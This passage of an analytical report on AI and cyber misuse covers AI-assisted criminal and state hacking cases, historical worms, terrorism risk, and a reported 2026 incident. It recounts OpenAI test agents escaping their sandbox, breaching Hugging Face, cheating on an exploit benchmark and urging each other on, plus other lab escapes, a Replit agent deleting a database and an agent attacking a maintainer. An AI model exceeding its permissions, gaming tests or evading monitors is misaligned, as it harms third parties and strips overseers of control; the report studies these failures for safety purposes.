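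Experienced criminals had a different advantage. They knew where a single break-in would give them access to many organisations. Anthropic describes several attackers whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Another attacker used Claude to help take data from thousands of organisations through a single supplier.

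The South Korean ringleader broke into 90 organisations separately. An attacker who understands which companies hold other companies' data can reach more than 90 organisations with a single break-in. An agent could presumably suggest such a target to a beginner who asked, but neither the amateur nor the South Korean is known to have attacked in this way.

| Attacker | Prior skill | Reach | Time | Known gain or harm |
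|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean ringleader | Three years in a security job | About 90 organisations | 13 months, of which 44 days with AI agents | 8.2 million records; $227 in payments |
| Amateur, probably in Ethiopia | Apparently very little | At least 14 companies | Unknown | Stolen data; no confirmed profit |
| Chinese-speaking operator | Unknown | Over 100 companies | About three weeks | Unknown |
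| Chinese state-sponsored group | High | A few of about 30 targets | Unknown | Espionage |
| Suspected ShinyHunters member | Experienced | About 200 organisations through one provider | Unknown | Stolen customer data |

Skilled attackers also work fast. Anthropic describes one break-in at a software company that went from first access to bulk data theft in hours, and another in which a single stolen credential led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In September Google described a theft of login details that took under six hours. These cases are good evidence that AI can take over the labour of an attack but poor evidence about novices, because an expert who chooses the target and prepares the agents has already supplied the skill that a novice lacks.

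### How unskilled the novices were

Korean headlines presented the ringleader as an outsider to computing. *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026) announces that "anyone can hack" has become reality and describes a man who had not studied computing. His degree was in arts and sports, and he told investigators that he had learned hacking from YouTube videos and blogs, so the description is accurate, though incomplete.

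But from 2019 to 2022 he worked at a security company, where his job was to carry out mock attacks. Those three years prepared him for this crime better than most computing degrees would have. He also made about 30 break-ins before he had any agents, so he was not a novice.

The Seoul police concluded from the case that a single hacker with AI can now do what used to take a whole criminal organisation. The jump in the man's rate supports this well, although he had six accomplices for the extortion. The police also concluded that AI is lowering the barrier to entry, but the case is weaker evidence for this because he could already hack without AI.

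Little is known about the Chinese-speaking operator's skill. The remark quoted in the title of IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) could be a judgement of either the operator or the attacks. If agents did almost all of the work, the quality of the attacks is weak evidence of the operator's skill.

A separate series of attacks in South Korea shows that a lone extortionist and a group with ties to China can now leave similar traces, which makes them hard to tell apart. In early October someone used AI agents to attack at least five banks and other lenders, exposing customers' personal information. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the police did not know whether they were looking for one person or a group. The security firm CrowdStrike thought the attacker might be a Chinese speaker who wanted money. 박 reports that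 the attacker used the same freely available program as the ringleader, and that Microsoft has linked the program to a Chinese hacking group's attacks on hundreds of organisations worldwide.

Of the three people whose cases became famous, one was close to a novice, one was a former professional, and one could be either. Anthropic's September report says that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but its examples are similarly mixed and include a state espionage operator and members of an established criminal collective. The case that best supports the claim is that of a politically motivated hacker who used stolen access to AI to run a campaign against several victims. Anthropic also says that it chose the most notable cases, so the mix of skilled and unskilled attackers among them is weak evidence about attackers in general.

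The ringleader was neither a novice nor an expert. He knew enough to recognise a promising target and to tell when an agent had gone wrong, but apparently not enough to attack on a large scale by himself. Many people have some security background, such as a few years in a junior job or a serious hobby, and they surely far outnumber elite hackers. If AI greatly multiplies their output, the number of attacks could grow quickly even if complete beginners still fail. That would be a less dramatic change than anyone being able to hack. These people also have careers to lose, and most of them learned their skills in jobs that teach people not to misuse them. Schneier expects that second protection to weaken when AI replaces training.

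### More break-ins, little money

In the South Korean case, the ringleader's rate of break-ins grew much faster than his income. AI helped him break in, but he still had to frighten companies into paying, which depended on phone calls, credible threats and each company's view of how damaging a leak would be. Of about 90 organisations breached, 38 received a demand and one paid. Even if his income had risen 17-fold, in proportion to his rate of break-ins, it would have grown from $227 to less than $4,000.

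The amateur also had no buyer for data from 14 companies. The operator who attacked the online shops may have done better, but nobody has shown it. Stealing data is now easier than finding someone who will pay for it, at least for people without the criminal connections that established groups already have. Suspected ShinyHunters members stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and displayed it on a public website to press the company to pay. One attacker claimed that they also collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had robbed.

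The attackers' income is a poor measure of the harm they do to other people. The 8.2 million stolen Korean records amount to about one for every six people in the country, though one person can appear in several. Copies of the records could circulate for years after an arrest. The companies must also investigate and repair their systems whether or not they pay, and some may face the fines the group used to threaten them.

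None of the three attackers is known to have halted a victim's operations, damaged machinery or endangered lives. The closest Anthropic's cases come to physical harm is a claim by suspected ShinyHunters members that they could remotely change the current of electric-car chargers in people's homes. Anthropic reports this only as a claim. The three campaigns rank between single breaches and mass attacks on the severity scale, and a more experienced attacker carried out the theft from thousands of organisations through one supplier.

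The difficulty of collecting a ransom protected the Korean companies because their attacker wanted money. It would not have stopped someone who wanted to delete their files, so it offers little reassurance about attackers who want to destroy things.

### Mistakes that gave them away

The amateur made careless mistakes that helped reveal his identity. He asked his stolen agent to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent while checking whether somebody had hacked one of his own machines. OALABS concluded from these and other clues that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa.

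AI gave him the ability to break in, but not the caution that usually comes with that ability. Agents also create a new kind of evidence, because a hacker who gives an agent orders in plain language may leave a record of his intentions as well as traces of what he did. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, has collected many of the logs that AI programs leave on attackers' computers and uses them to study what the attackers wanted.

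Skill helps attackers avoid being traced, but less than one might expect. One French-speaking member of the ShinyHunters cluster ran a large automated operation to collect stolen credentials, but exposed the address of one of his own servers. The South Korean ringleader had years of professional experience, but police traced him partly through victims' access records and found the AI running on his computer when they searched his home.

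These cases do not show that attackers who use AI are easy to catch, because careful attackers are not identified and so do not appear in case studies like these. The ringleader's use of AI also had little to do with his capture. One victim complained in June, more than two months before the ringleader began using agents, and the police traced him through his accomplices and arrested him on 15 October.

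That inquiry took about four months, which is quick for a case with seven suspects and 90 victims. In that time, the ringleader would have broken into about ten more organisations at his old rate, or about 165 at the rate he reached with agents. The Seoul police had built an AI system to analyse the evidence, and they will need it if attackers can now find victims faster than detectives can interview them.

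## Accidents and reckless testing

Unlike the attackers in South Korea and Ethiopia, a reckless user does not choose to break into other people's systems, so neither a lack of motive nor the difficulty of collecting a ransom prevents the damage. Such accidents happened long before AI agents existed.

### Programs that nobody could call back

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the internet. He wanted to expose weak security, and he designed the worm to use too little of each machine's time to disturb anyone. It checked whether a machine already held a copy, but Morris feared that administrators would fake the answer, so one time in seven it copied itself regardless. He had badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine, and copies piled up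 until computers stopped working. A common but rough estimate is that it affected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. The appeals court that upheld his conviction put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site.

When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

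Self-spreading software is hard to recall because each copy runs on someone else's machine and makes more copies without its author's involvement. The author has no list of the copies and often no way to control them. Deleting most of them achieves little while the machines remain vulnerable. If the number of copies doubles every ten minutes, one copy becomes 6,000 in just over two hours. If defenders then delete 99% of them, the remaining 60 grow back to 6,000 in 66 minutes.

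NotPetya, released on 27 June 2017, did far more damage. The American and British governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence. The malware was disguised as ransomware but simply made computers unusable. It spread from Ukraine to companies in dozens of other countries within hours. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

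Nobody outside the Russian government knows how far NotPetya's developers meant it to spread. They may not have cared, which would make the attack reckless as well as malicious. But they probably didn't want it to reach Russia, where the state-controlled oil company Rosneft reported an attack on the day of the outbreak. NotPetya's $10 billion in damage is only a thousandth of the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe.

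### A test that broke into another company

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had left off the safeguards that restrict its public models because it wanted to know the most that the tested models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of what followed was done by agents running on a research model that the company never intended to release.

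The agents escaped the environment that was meant to isolate them. They got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging system. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

The agents were looking for answers to the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. Most of the agents had already got the correct answers by cheating. They carried on because they had read a public description of the test and inferred that a correct answer alone would not count. OpenAI's version required nothing more than a correct answer, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

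METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way to cheat that worked on every task, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Another had doubts but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO".

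The known harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had altered the public models or datasets. This is fortunate, because many other organisations download those files. In the ShinyHunters cases, experienced criminals used one supplier to reach thousands of victims, and Hugging Face would be an attractive target for someone who intended harm.

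### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. Its staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so the staff switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The models that carried out the attack had been running without such safeguards.

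Hugging Face had already gone to the police when it announced the break-in on 16 July, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI says one of its security alerts prompted an investigation on 19 July, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. So for at least four days after the attack became public, OpenAI did not know that its own agents had carried it out. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

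OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a June alert did not stop the evaluation. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled an internal service. The security team repaired it and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the people leading the repair did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

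OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. Staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company has also isolated its tests more strongly and is training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause, announced in August, in some training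 of models intended for release.

### Another escape in September

These changes did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that in its safety case, the written argument for why the training was safe, it had assumed the model could not do this.

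The company responded much faster this time. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that an automated alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. In the earlier case, OpenAI began stopping the tests 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. OpenAI considered the September escape less serious than the earlier incidents, but it halted the training run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It announced the wider pause on 25 September and, IANS reports, planned to keep it until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system's security further.

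The comparison suggests that OpenAI got better at detecting escapes before it became able to prevent them. Quick detection helps while the agents run on the laboratory's own computers, because the laboratory can switch them off. It would help much less if an agent had released something that spread by itself.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth before safety. The state still has to prove these allegations.

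OpenAI told the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state also lists incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. The state says OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

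| | OpenAI's account | California's allegation |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI learned of the attack | Its own alert on 19 July led to the discovery | Hugging Face told it, days after the attack |
| The test environment | OpenAI had tested and validated it beforehand | It was flawed, and OpenAI did not supervise it properly |
| Earlier warnings | Some should have led to an earlier response | OpenAI ignored or missed them |
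| Other incidents | A small number of cases found by 28 July, none as severe | More than 80 losses of control in testing |

The two accounts of the discovery conflict. California attributes its account to OpenAI, but OpenAI has published a different one. If the state is right, OpenAI's monitoring failed completely in July, and the company found out only because its victim was competent enough to notice.

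The two counts of other incidents could both be correct. One dates from July and the other from November, after months of further investigation, and the larger one may include minor cases. The 80 could include both the September escape and the attack on Hugging Face, which differed greatly in severity. If the allegation is true, escapes were not rare, but the count is a poor measure of the damage they did.

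OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said the company takes the problem seriously and has published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reply does not address the figure of 80. California also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, but OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

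The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the alleged practices. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but a court could count violations differently. The case relies on general unfair competition and public nuisance laws. California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

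### Whether expertise protects against recklessness

The clearest known case of reckless use came from OpenAI, a leading laboratory with its own security team, rather than from the criminals or teenagers that most warnings about AI and hacking describe. A court might not find that OpenAI broke the law, but by its own account it tested dangerous abilities without monitoring that it already used elsewhere, and resumed the tests after an outage whose wider significance it had not understood. In its defence, nobody can measure what a model can do without letting it try, and OpenAI believed that the environment was secure.

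Expertise had not protected anyone in the earlier cases either. Morris was a skilled programmer whose father was a senior scientist at the US government's computer security centre, and professionals wrote NotPetya. In all three cases, skilled people built or ran something powerful and either misjudged where it would go or did not care. Their skill made the mistake possible, because a beginner in 1988 could not have written Morris's worm.

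Anthropic also disclosed three escapes after reviewing more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests, according to 北京商报. A configuration error had left the test environments less isolated than intended, and Anthropic's models reached real servers. In response, the company moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work.

Three escapes in 141,000 runs is a rate of one in 47,000, or about 21 per million. The rate is a poor guide to other settings, because these runs asked models to attack things, which most users never do, and because one configuration error can affect many runs at once. But it does show why even careful laboratories have accidents. They run the most capable models a great many times on tasks that reward breaking in. A hobbyist doing the same might well have more accidents per run.

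Expertise seems to help more after an accident. The two companies affected by Anthropic's escapes had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A hobbyist would probably not review thousands of old records or know whom to warn, and might have good reason to keep quiet. Despite its delays, OpenAI could reconstruct what its agents had done and help its victim.

Laboratories also compete, and the least cautious one can cause an accident that affects everybody, as with the unilateralist's curse. A laboratory that delays its tests to isolate them better bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to outside organizations such as Hugging Face. Knowing more about security does not change that incentive, though the prospect of lawsuits might change it.

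### Ordinary users with capable agents

Most people who use AI agents get them from a company that has added safeguards. In one test, ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Even if this held more widely, a hundredfold reduction per run would still allow as many accidents in total if people ran the models 100 times as often. Someone who runs an open-weight model with their own software may have none of these safeguards.

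Ordinary users give agents wide permissions, and there are documented cases of harm. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a programming agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it not to change anything. He later recovered the data. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a popular program for drawing graphs, rejected code from a stranger's AI agent, and the agent published an article attacking him. Neither agent broke into anyone else's computer.

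There is better evidence that careless supervision leads agents into other people's systems, but it comes from an experiment. In Yu and colleagues' penetration test, people using an agent went outside the permitted targets far more often than people without one, even though they were fairly skilled and had written instructions. An ordinary user may give an agent no limits and may unknowingly set it an impossible task. Impossible tasks contributed most to OpenAI's agents going out of bounds.

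An ordinary user's accident would usually be much smaller than OpenAI's. About 1,200 agents took part in the July incident, and the ones that did most of the damage used enormous amounts of computing. Few individuals could pay for that, and most would notice the bill. The main exception is a program that spreads by itself, such as the Morris worm, which a student started. Such a program runs on its victims' computers, so the person who starts it needs few resources.

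This is why the inexperienced user imagined by Guru and colleagues, who creates such a program by accident, deserves more attention than the usual careless user. Guru and colleagues do not claim to have found a real case. Anthropic had banned the accounts they studied for malicious activity, so those accounts would be unlikely to include one. To cause a large accident, the program would also have to leave the user's machine and spread faster than people could fix the flaw it used. The Morris worm did both, but the internet then had about 60,000 machines and hardly any defences.

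People who run AI agents could also help spread an attack they didn't create. On 25 September OpenAI published research on text that takes control of an AI agent and makes it pass the same text on to other agents, much as a worm copies itself. 北京商报 reports that this happened only in simulations, and that OpenAI saw no effect on the outside world. If such text ever worked outside simulations, it would spread most easily through agents that can read messages from strangers and send their own without asking permission, and many people want an agent because it can do that.

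## Which actors are most likely to misuse capable systems

A careless user can cause an accident, and the largest known accident came from a leading laboratory. People who intend harm differ in their goals, budgets and fears. Who is most likely to misuse AI is a separate question from whose misuse would do the most damage. The usual answer to the first is criminals, and to the second, hostile states, which are the most capable, or terrorists, who have the fewest restraints.

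The table compares eight kinds of attacker. Hacktivists hack for a political cause, and proxies work for a government without openly belonging to it.

| Actor | Motive | Resources | Main restraint | What AI adds | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Spying and sabotage; for North Korea, also money | Large budgets, trained staff | Retaliation; fear of losing secret access | Speed; more targets for the same staff | Strong |
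| Criminal groups | Money | From almost nothing to millions of dollars | Arrest; victims must be able to pay | Labour and speed | Strong |
| State-linked proxies | A government's aims, sometimes money too | Modest, with some official protection | The sponsor's wishes | Skills they lack; new tools | Strong in a few cases |
| Hacktivists | Political attention | Small, unless a state helps | Arrest | Research and technical skill | A few cases |
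| Thrill-seeking teenagers | Fun, status, spending money | Spare time, sometimes real skill | Arrest, often long afterwards | Faster programming | Mostly police statements |
| Insiders | Grievance or money | Access they already have | Easy to identify; a job to lose | Technical skill; false identities for applicants | Good for North Korean applicants, thin for others |
| Terrorists | Fear and political change | Very uneven | Police and intelligence services | Technical skill, in principle | No major cyberattack confirmed |
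| Groups that want mass death | Bringing about a catastrophe | Usually small | Their own incompetence; police | Possibly the expertise they lack | No attack confirmed |

### Whether criminals misuse AI most

BISI, a British security think tank, expects criminals to benefit most in the short term, for two reasons. AI lets groups with little skill run campaigns that used to need specialists. Criminals can also start using it at once, whereas laws and regulations slow governments down.

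There is good evidence for the first reason. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack on poorly protected devices. The second reason is doubtful. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports the opposite order, with state-sponsored groups experimenting with AI-run attacks first and criminals adopting them by the spring of 2026.

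In a forecast of the threat up to 2025, the NCSC concluded that attackers of all types, skilled and less skilled, were using AI to varying degrees. AI-Radar's *State-Sponsored Hackers Enhance Cyberattacks with AI* reports that Google found state-sponsored groups from Iran, North Korea, China and Russia using its Gemini model.

Which actors are most likely to misuse capable systems depends on whether likelihood is measured per actor or by total attacks. A state hacking unit is probably more likely to use AI than a randomly chosen criminal, because it has a budget, trained staff and orders to attack. But criminals are far more numerous and can profit from almost any victim, so they probably carry out more AI-assisted attacks in total, although nobody has a reliable count.

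Known attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure appear to be linked to states more often than to criminals. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a lecture by Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. His agency managed more than 200 incidents affecting this infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, and believed that around 75% had links to states. The figure covers attacks with and without AI, but excludes those the agency never heard about, which may more often be criminal.

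In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to have the money, data and expertise to make full use of AI in advanced operations in the near term. It expected most other groups to adapt commercial and open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya agreed in its commentary on the Five Eyes statement of June 2026. The prediction about other groups has held up well, but the one about states looks weaker now that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

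States can use downloadable models too. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that a group linked to China attacked American medical facilities and ran its own AI model on cloud computers it had broken into. AI companies' records may therefore understate misuse by states as well as by criminals.

Cisco Talos found that attackers' existing skill still has a large effect on what they achieve with AI. Novices could make malicious tools, but with limited capabilities and success, while advanced users built far more complex ones. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that AI has removed the skill advantage that once set state-sponsored hackers apart.

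Some attackers who look independent also turn out to work for states. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists as confirmed a 2024 case in which CyberAv3ngers used ChatGPT to research industrial controllers. The group presents itself as hacktivist, but the US government links it to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The same list includes a North Korean who used a false identity to get a job at KnowBe4, a security training company. AI is more useful to an outsider trying to get hired than to an ordinary insider, who already has access and gains little from an AI that can break in.

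The evidence about independent hacktivists mostly concerns their motives. A Google analyst quoted by TechRound describes a surge in pro-Russian hacktivism, and ImmuniWeb's *Teen Arrested For The Internet Café Operator Hack* mentions an indictment over attacks on critical infrastructure by two such groups. This shows that some hacktivists are willing to attack such targets, but not what AI adds to their attacks.

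### GREYVIBE

The best-documented proxy is GREYVIBE. The security company WithSecure named it in May 2026. The group had been attacking Ukrainian soldiers, officials and businesses since at least August 2025. Its members speak Russian and keep Moscow working hours. WithSecure is highly confident that the attacks serve Russian state interests, moderately confident that the group has ties to cybercrime, and less confident that current or former criminals belong to it. The group's exact relationship with the Russian state is unclear.

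GREYVIBE used ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Ideogram throughout its operations. AI produced pictures for fake websites, helped write and disguise malware, and drafted commands for computers the group had already broken into. Human operators still did much of the deception. Some posed as women on Telegram to win the trust of Ukrainian soldiers before infecting their devices.

WithSecure rates the group as low-to-moderately sophisticated. Its members uploaded test copies of their malware to a public scanning service and gave early files names such as "totallyunsus". One of their programs, probably written with AI's help, had design flaws that let WithSecure observe some of the group's activity for months. AI probably helped a mediocre group keep operating for most of a year and also helped expose it.

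How much the group depended on AI is less clear. WithSecure says in its report that AI may have filled gaps in the group's skills, sped up its work and made its tools harder to connect with earlier attacks. In a promotional post, the company makes the stronger claim that groups which previously lacked the skills for such an operation "can now run it". But WithSecure based its low rating partly on the group's heavy reliance on AI, so the rating is not independent evidence that AI made up for missing skill. An early version of the group's main malware, whose author is unknown, also turned up in apparently unrelated criminal attacks, so the group may have got part of its toolkit from other criminals.

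The GREYVIBE case may be more informative about states than about novices. A government that can get useful work out of mediocre proxies can run more operations than its own staff could and deny them more easily, but it has less control over the proxies. GREYVIBE installed cryptocurrency-mining software on a few victims' computers, which could earn its members money but would not help Russian intelligence.

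### The Japanese teenagers

In early 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 for allegedly using other people's login details to obtain phone lines from Rakuten Mobile. According to The Japan Times (2025), they obtained about 2,500 lines in six months and sold them for ¥7.5 million (roughly $50,000) in cryptocurrency, which they spent on game consoles and online casinos. One of them said he wanted to attract attention with a sophisticated crime.

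In December 2025, police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on the internet café chain Kaikatsu Club. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he allegedly took about 7.25 million sets of membership information over three days in January. He announced the attack in advance, reported its success live on social media and told investigators that it was fun to find vulnerabilities.

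The evidence that AI mattered in these cases is weak. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades the AI use in both as "suspected", its lowest grade. In the Kaikatsu case, the claim that the boy built his program with ChatGPT comes from the police. Press accounts of the Rakuten case differ. The Japan Times says the program itself used ChatGPT, whereas The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025) says both that the boys created the program with generative AI and that they used ChatGPT to work more efficiently. They probably used ChatGPT somehow, but it isn't clear that they needed it.

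The Kaikatsu suspects also had technical experience. Jiji Press reports that the 17-year-old began programming in elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition, although Rankiteo's *Rakuten Mobile* claims that he had "no technical background". Police arrested a second suspect, aged 18, in July 2026. According to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026), he had taught himself programming from about the age of eight and once came third in a cybersecurity competition. He allegedly sent more than 7.24 million commands to the company's server in three days, or about 28 a second, which an ordinary program can do without AI. He denies parts of the allegations.

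A third Japanese case gives a clearer idea of what AI added. A 15-year-old admitted to cancelling 46,812 accounts on the anime service Bandai Channel in November 2025. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* says he found the flaw himself by analysing the company's data traffic. According to Hiru News, he told police that he had written the original code and asked ChatGPT for help because the code ran slowly. By his account, AI sped up an attack he could already carry out.

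Other young people got the programs from their friends. The boys in the Rakuten case passed theirs to another teenager, who used it for a separate break-in. The Kaikatsu program circulated in a group chat, and police believe that a sixth-grade boy, about 12 years old, may have taken part in the attack. Lipson's 2002 account describes attacks spreading in much the same way. AI may help skilled teenagers write such programs faster, but their friends need only a copy to carry out an attack.

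Teenagers who attack for fun don't need a victim who can pay, and the threat of punishment is distant. Police made the two Kaikatsu arrests nearly 11 and 18 months after the attack. Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (2026) reports that a 20-year-old American member of Scattered Spider, a loose network of young hackers, received a ten-year sentence in August 2025. Such severe penalties for young adults may not deter a 15-year-old.

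### Whose misuse would do the most damage

States have done the most damage so far. Russia's NotPetya attack cost far more than any of the AI-assisted attacks by criminals or teenagers described earlier. Fear of retaliation and dependence on the world economy restrain states, but these restraints weaken in wartime and do not prevent misjudgement.

Terrorists have less to lose, but they have achieved little with cyberattacks. MITRE's *Using Intent Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks* (2023) warned that it might be "only a matter of time" before terrorist organisations used malware against critical infrastructure in the United States. Three years later, nobody has publicly confirmed a successful attack of that kind. Most terrorists also have political aims that the end of civilisation would not serve. The exceptions are the rare groups that want mass death, of which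 Aum Shinrikyo is the best studied.

### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help avert. He later taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change followed a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons, and its senior members included a doctor and a man with graduate training in virology.

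On 20 March 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had hoped to start a war between the United States and Japan. The cult had also attempted biological attacks over several years, apparently without harming anyone.

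*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on accounts from key insiders to study why the cult's weapons programmes ran into such difficulty. Presenting the first edition, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, stressed that biological work requires "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, adds that the cult faced several obstacles, and that overcoming one would only have brought it to the next. He also blames bungling by the cult, which had a short attention span and pursued fantasies such as earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space.

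Bleek finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in this history. Leitenberg (2018) gives reasons for reassurance in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*. After 2001, prominent figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years, but it did not happen. Al-Qaeda gave its biological work to an unqualified man who achieved nothing. The Islamic State had money and controlled a large city, yet its chemical attacks reportedly caused very few casualties. Leitenberg rated the threat from terrorists as very low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alike. The main exception was the anthrax letters of 2001, which Leitenberg attributes to a highly trained researcher at a leading US biodefence facility. On this reading, few people want to cause mass death, and those who do usually lack the expertise.

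The same facts can also be cause for concern. If incompetence stopped these groups, AI could remove that protection. The effect would depend on how many obstacles AI lowers. Suppose a group has to overcome five obstacles and has a 20% chance with each. It would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. If AI removed one obstacle, the group would still succeed only once in 625. But if AI raised the chance to 60% for all five, it would succeed about once in 13. These numbers are invented, but they show why broad competence could matter far more than help with a single obstacle.

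Some of Aum's problems would have been hard for AI to fix. Written advice is a poor substitute for laboratory experience, and a leader who loses interest in one weapon after another may also ignore good advice. A cyberattack requires no laboratory, and an AI agent can test its own programs, so the lack of practical skill that held Aum back would matter less. But a cyberattack could kill people on that scale only indirectly, for example by disabling services they depend on.

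The historical record is too short to show which reading is right. In the 36 years since Aum's first attempts, no group has caused mass death of the kind the cult wanted. If the yearly chance of this happening were constant, that record would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with any value from zero to about 8%. Even a precise estimate would describe a period when such groups had no AI to help them.

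### The "malicious mentor" and the profit motive

RAND's Jim Mitre warned a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least human-level ability across a wide range of mental tasks, might become a "malicious mentor" (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). It could explain to non-experts each step in developing a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware, and so increase the number of people able to make one. Mitre conceded that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building it, but he argued that technology was also making the practical work easier and that AI agents might do some of it.

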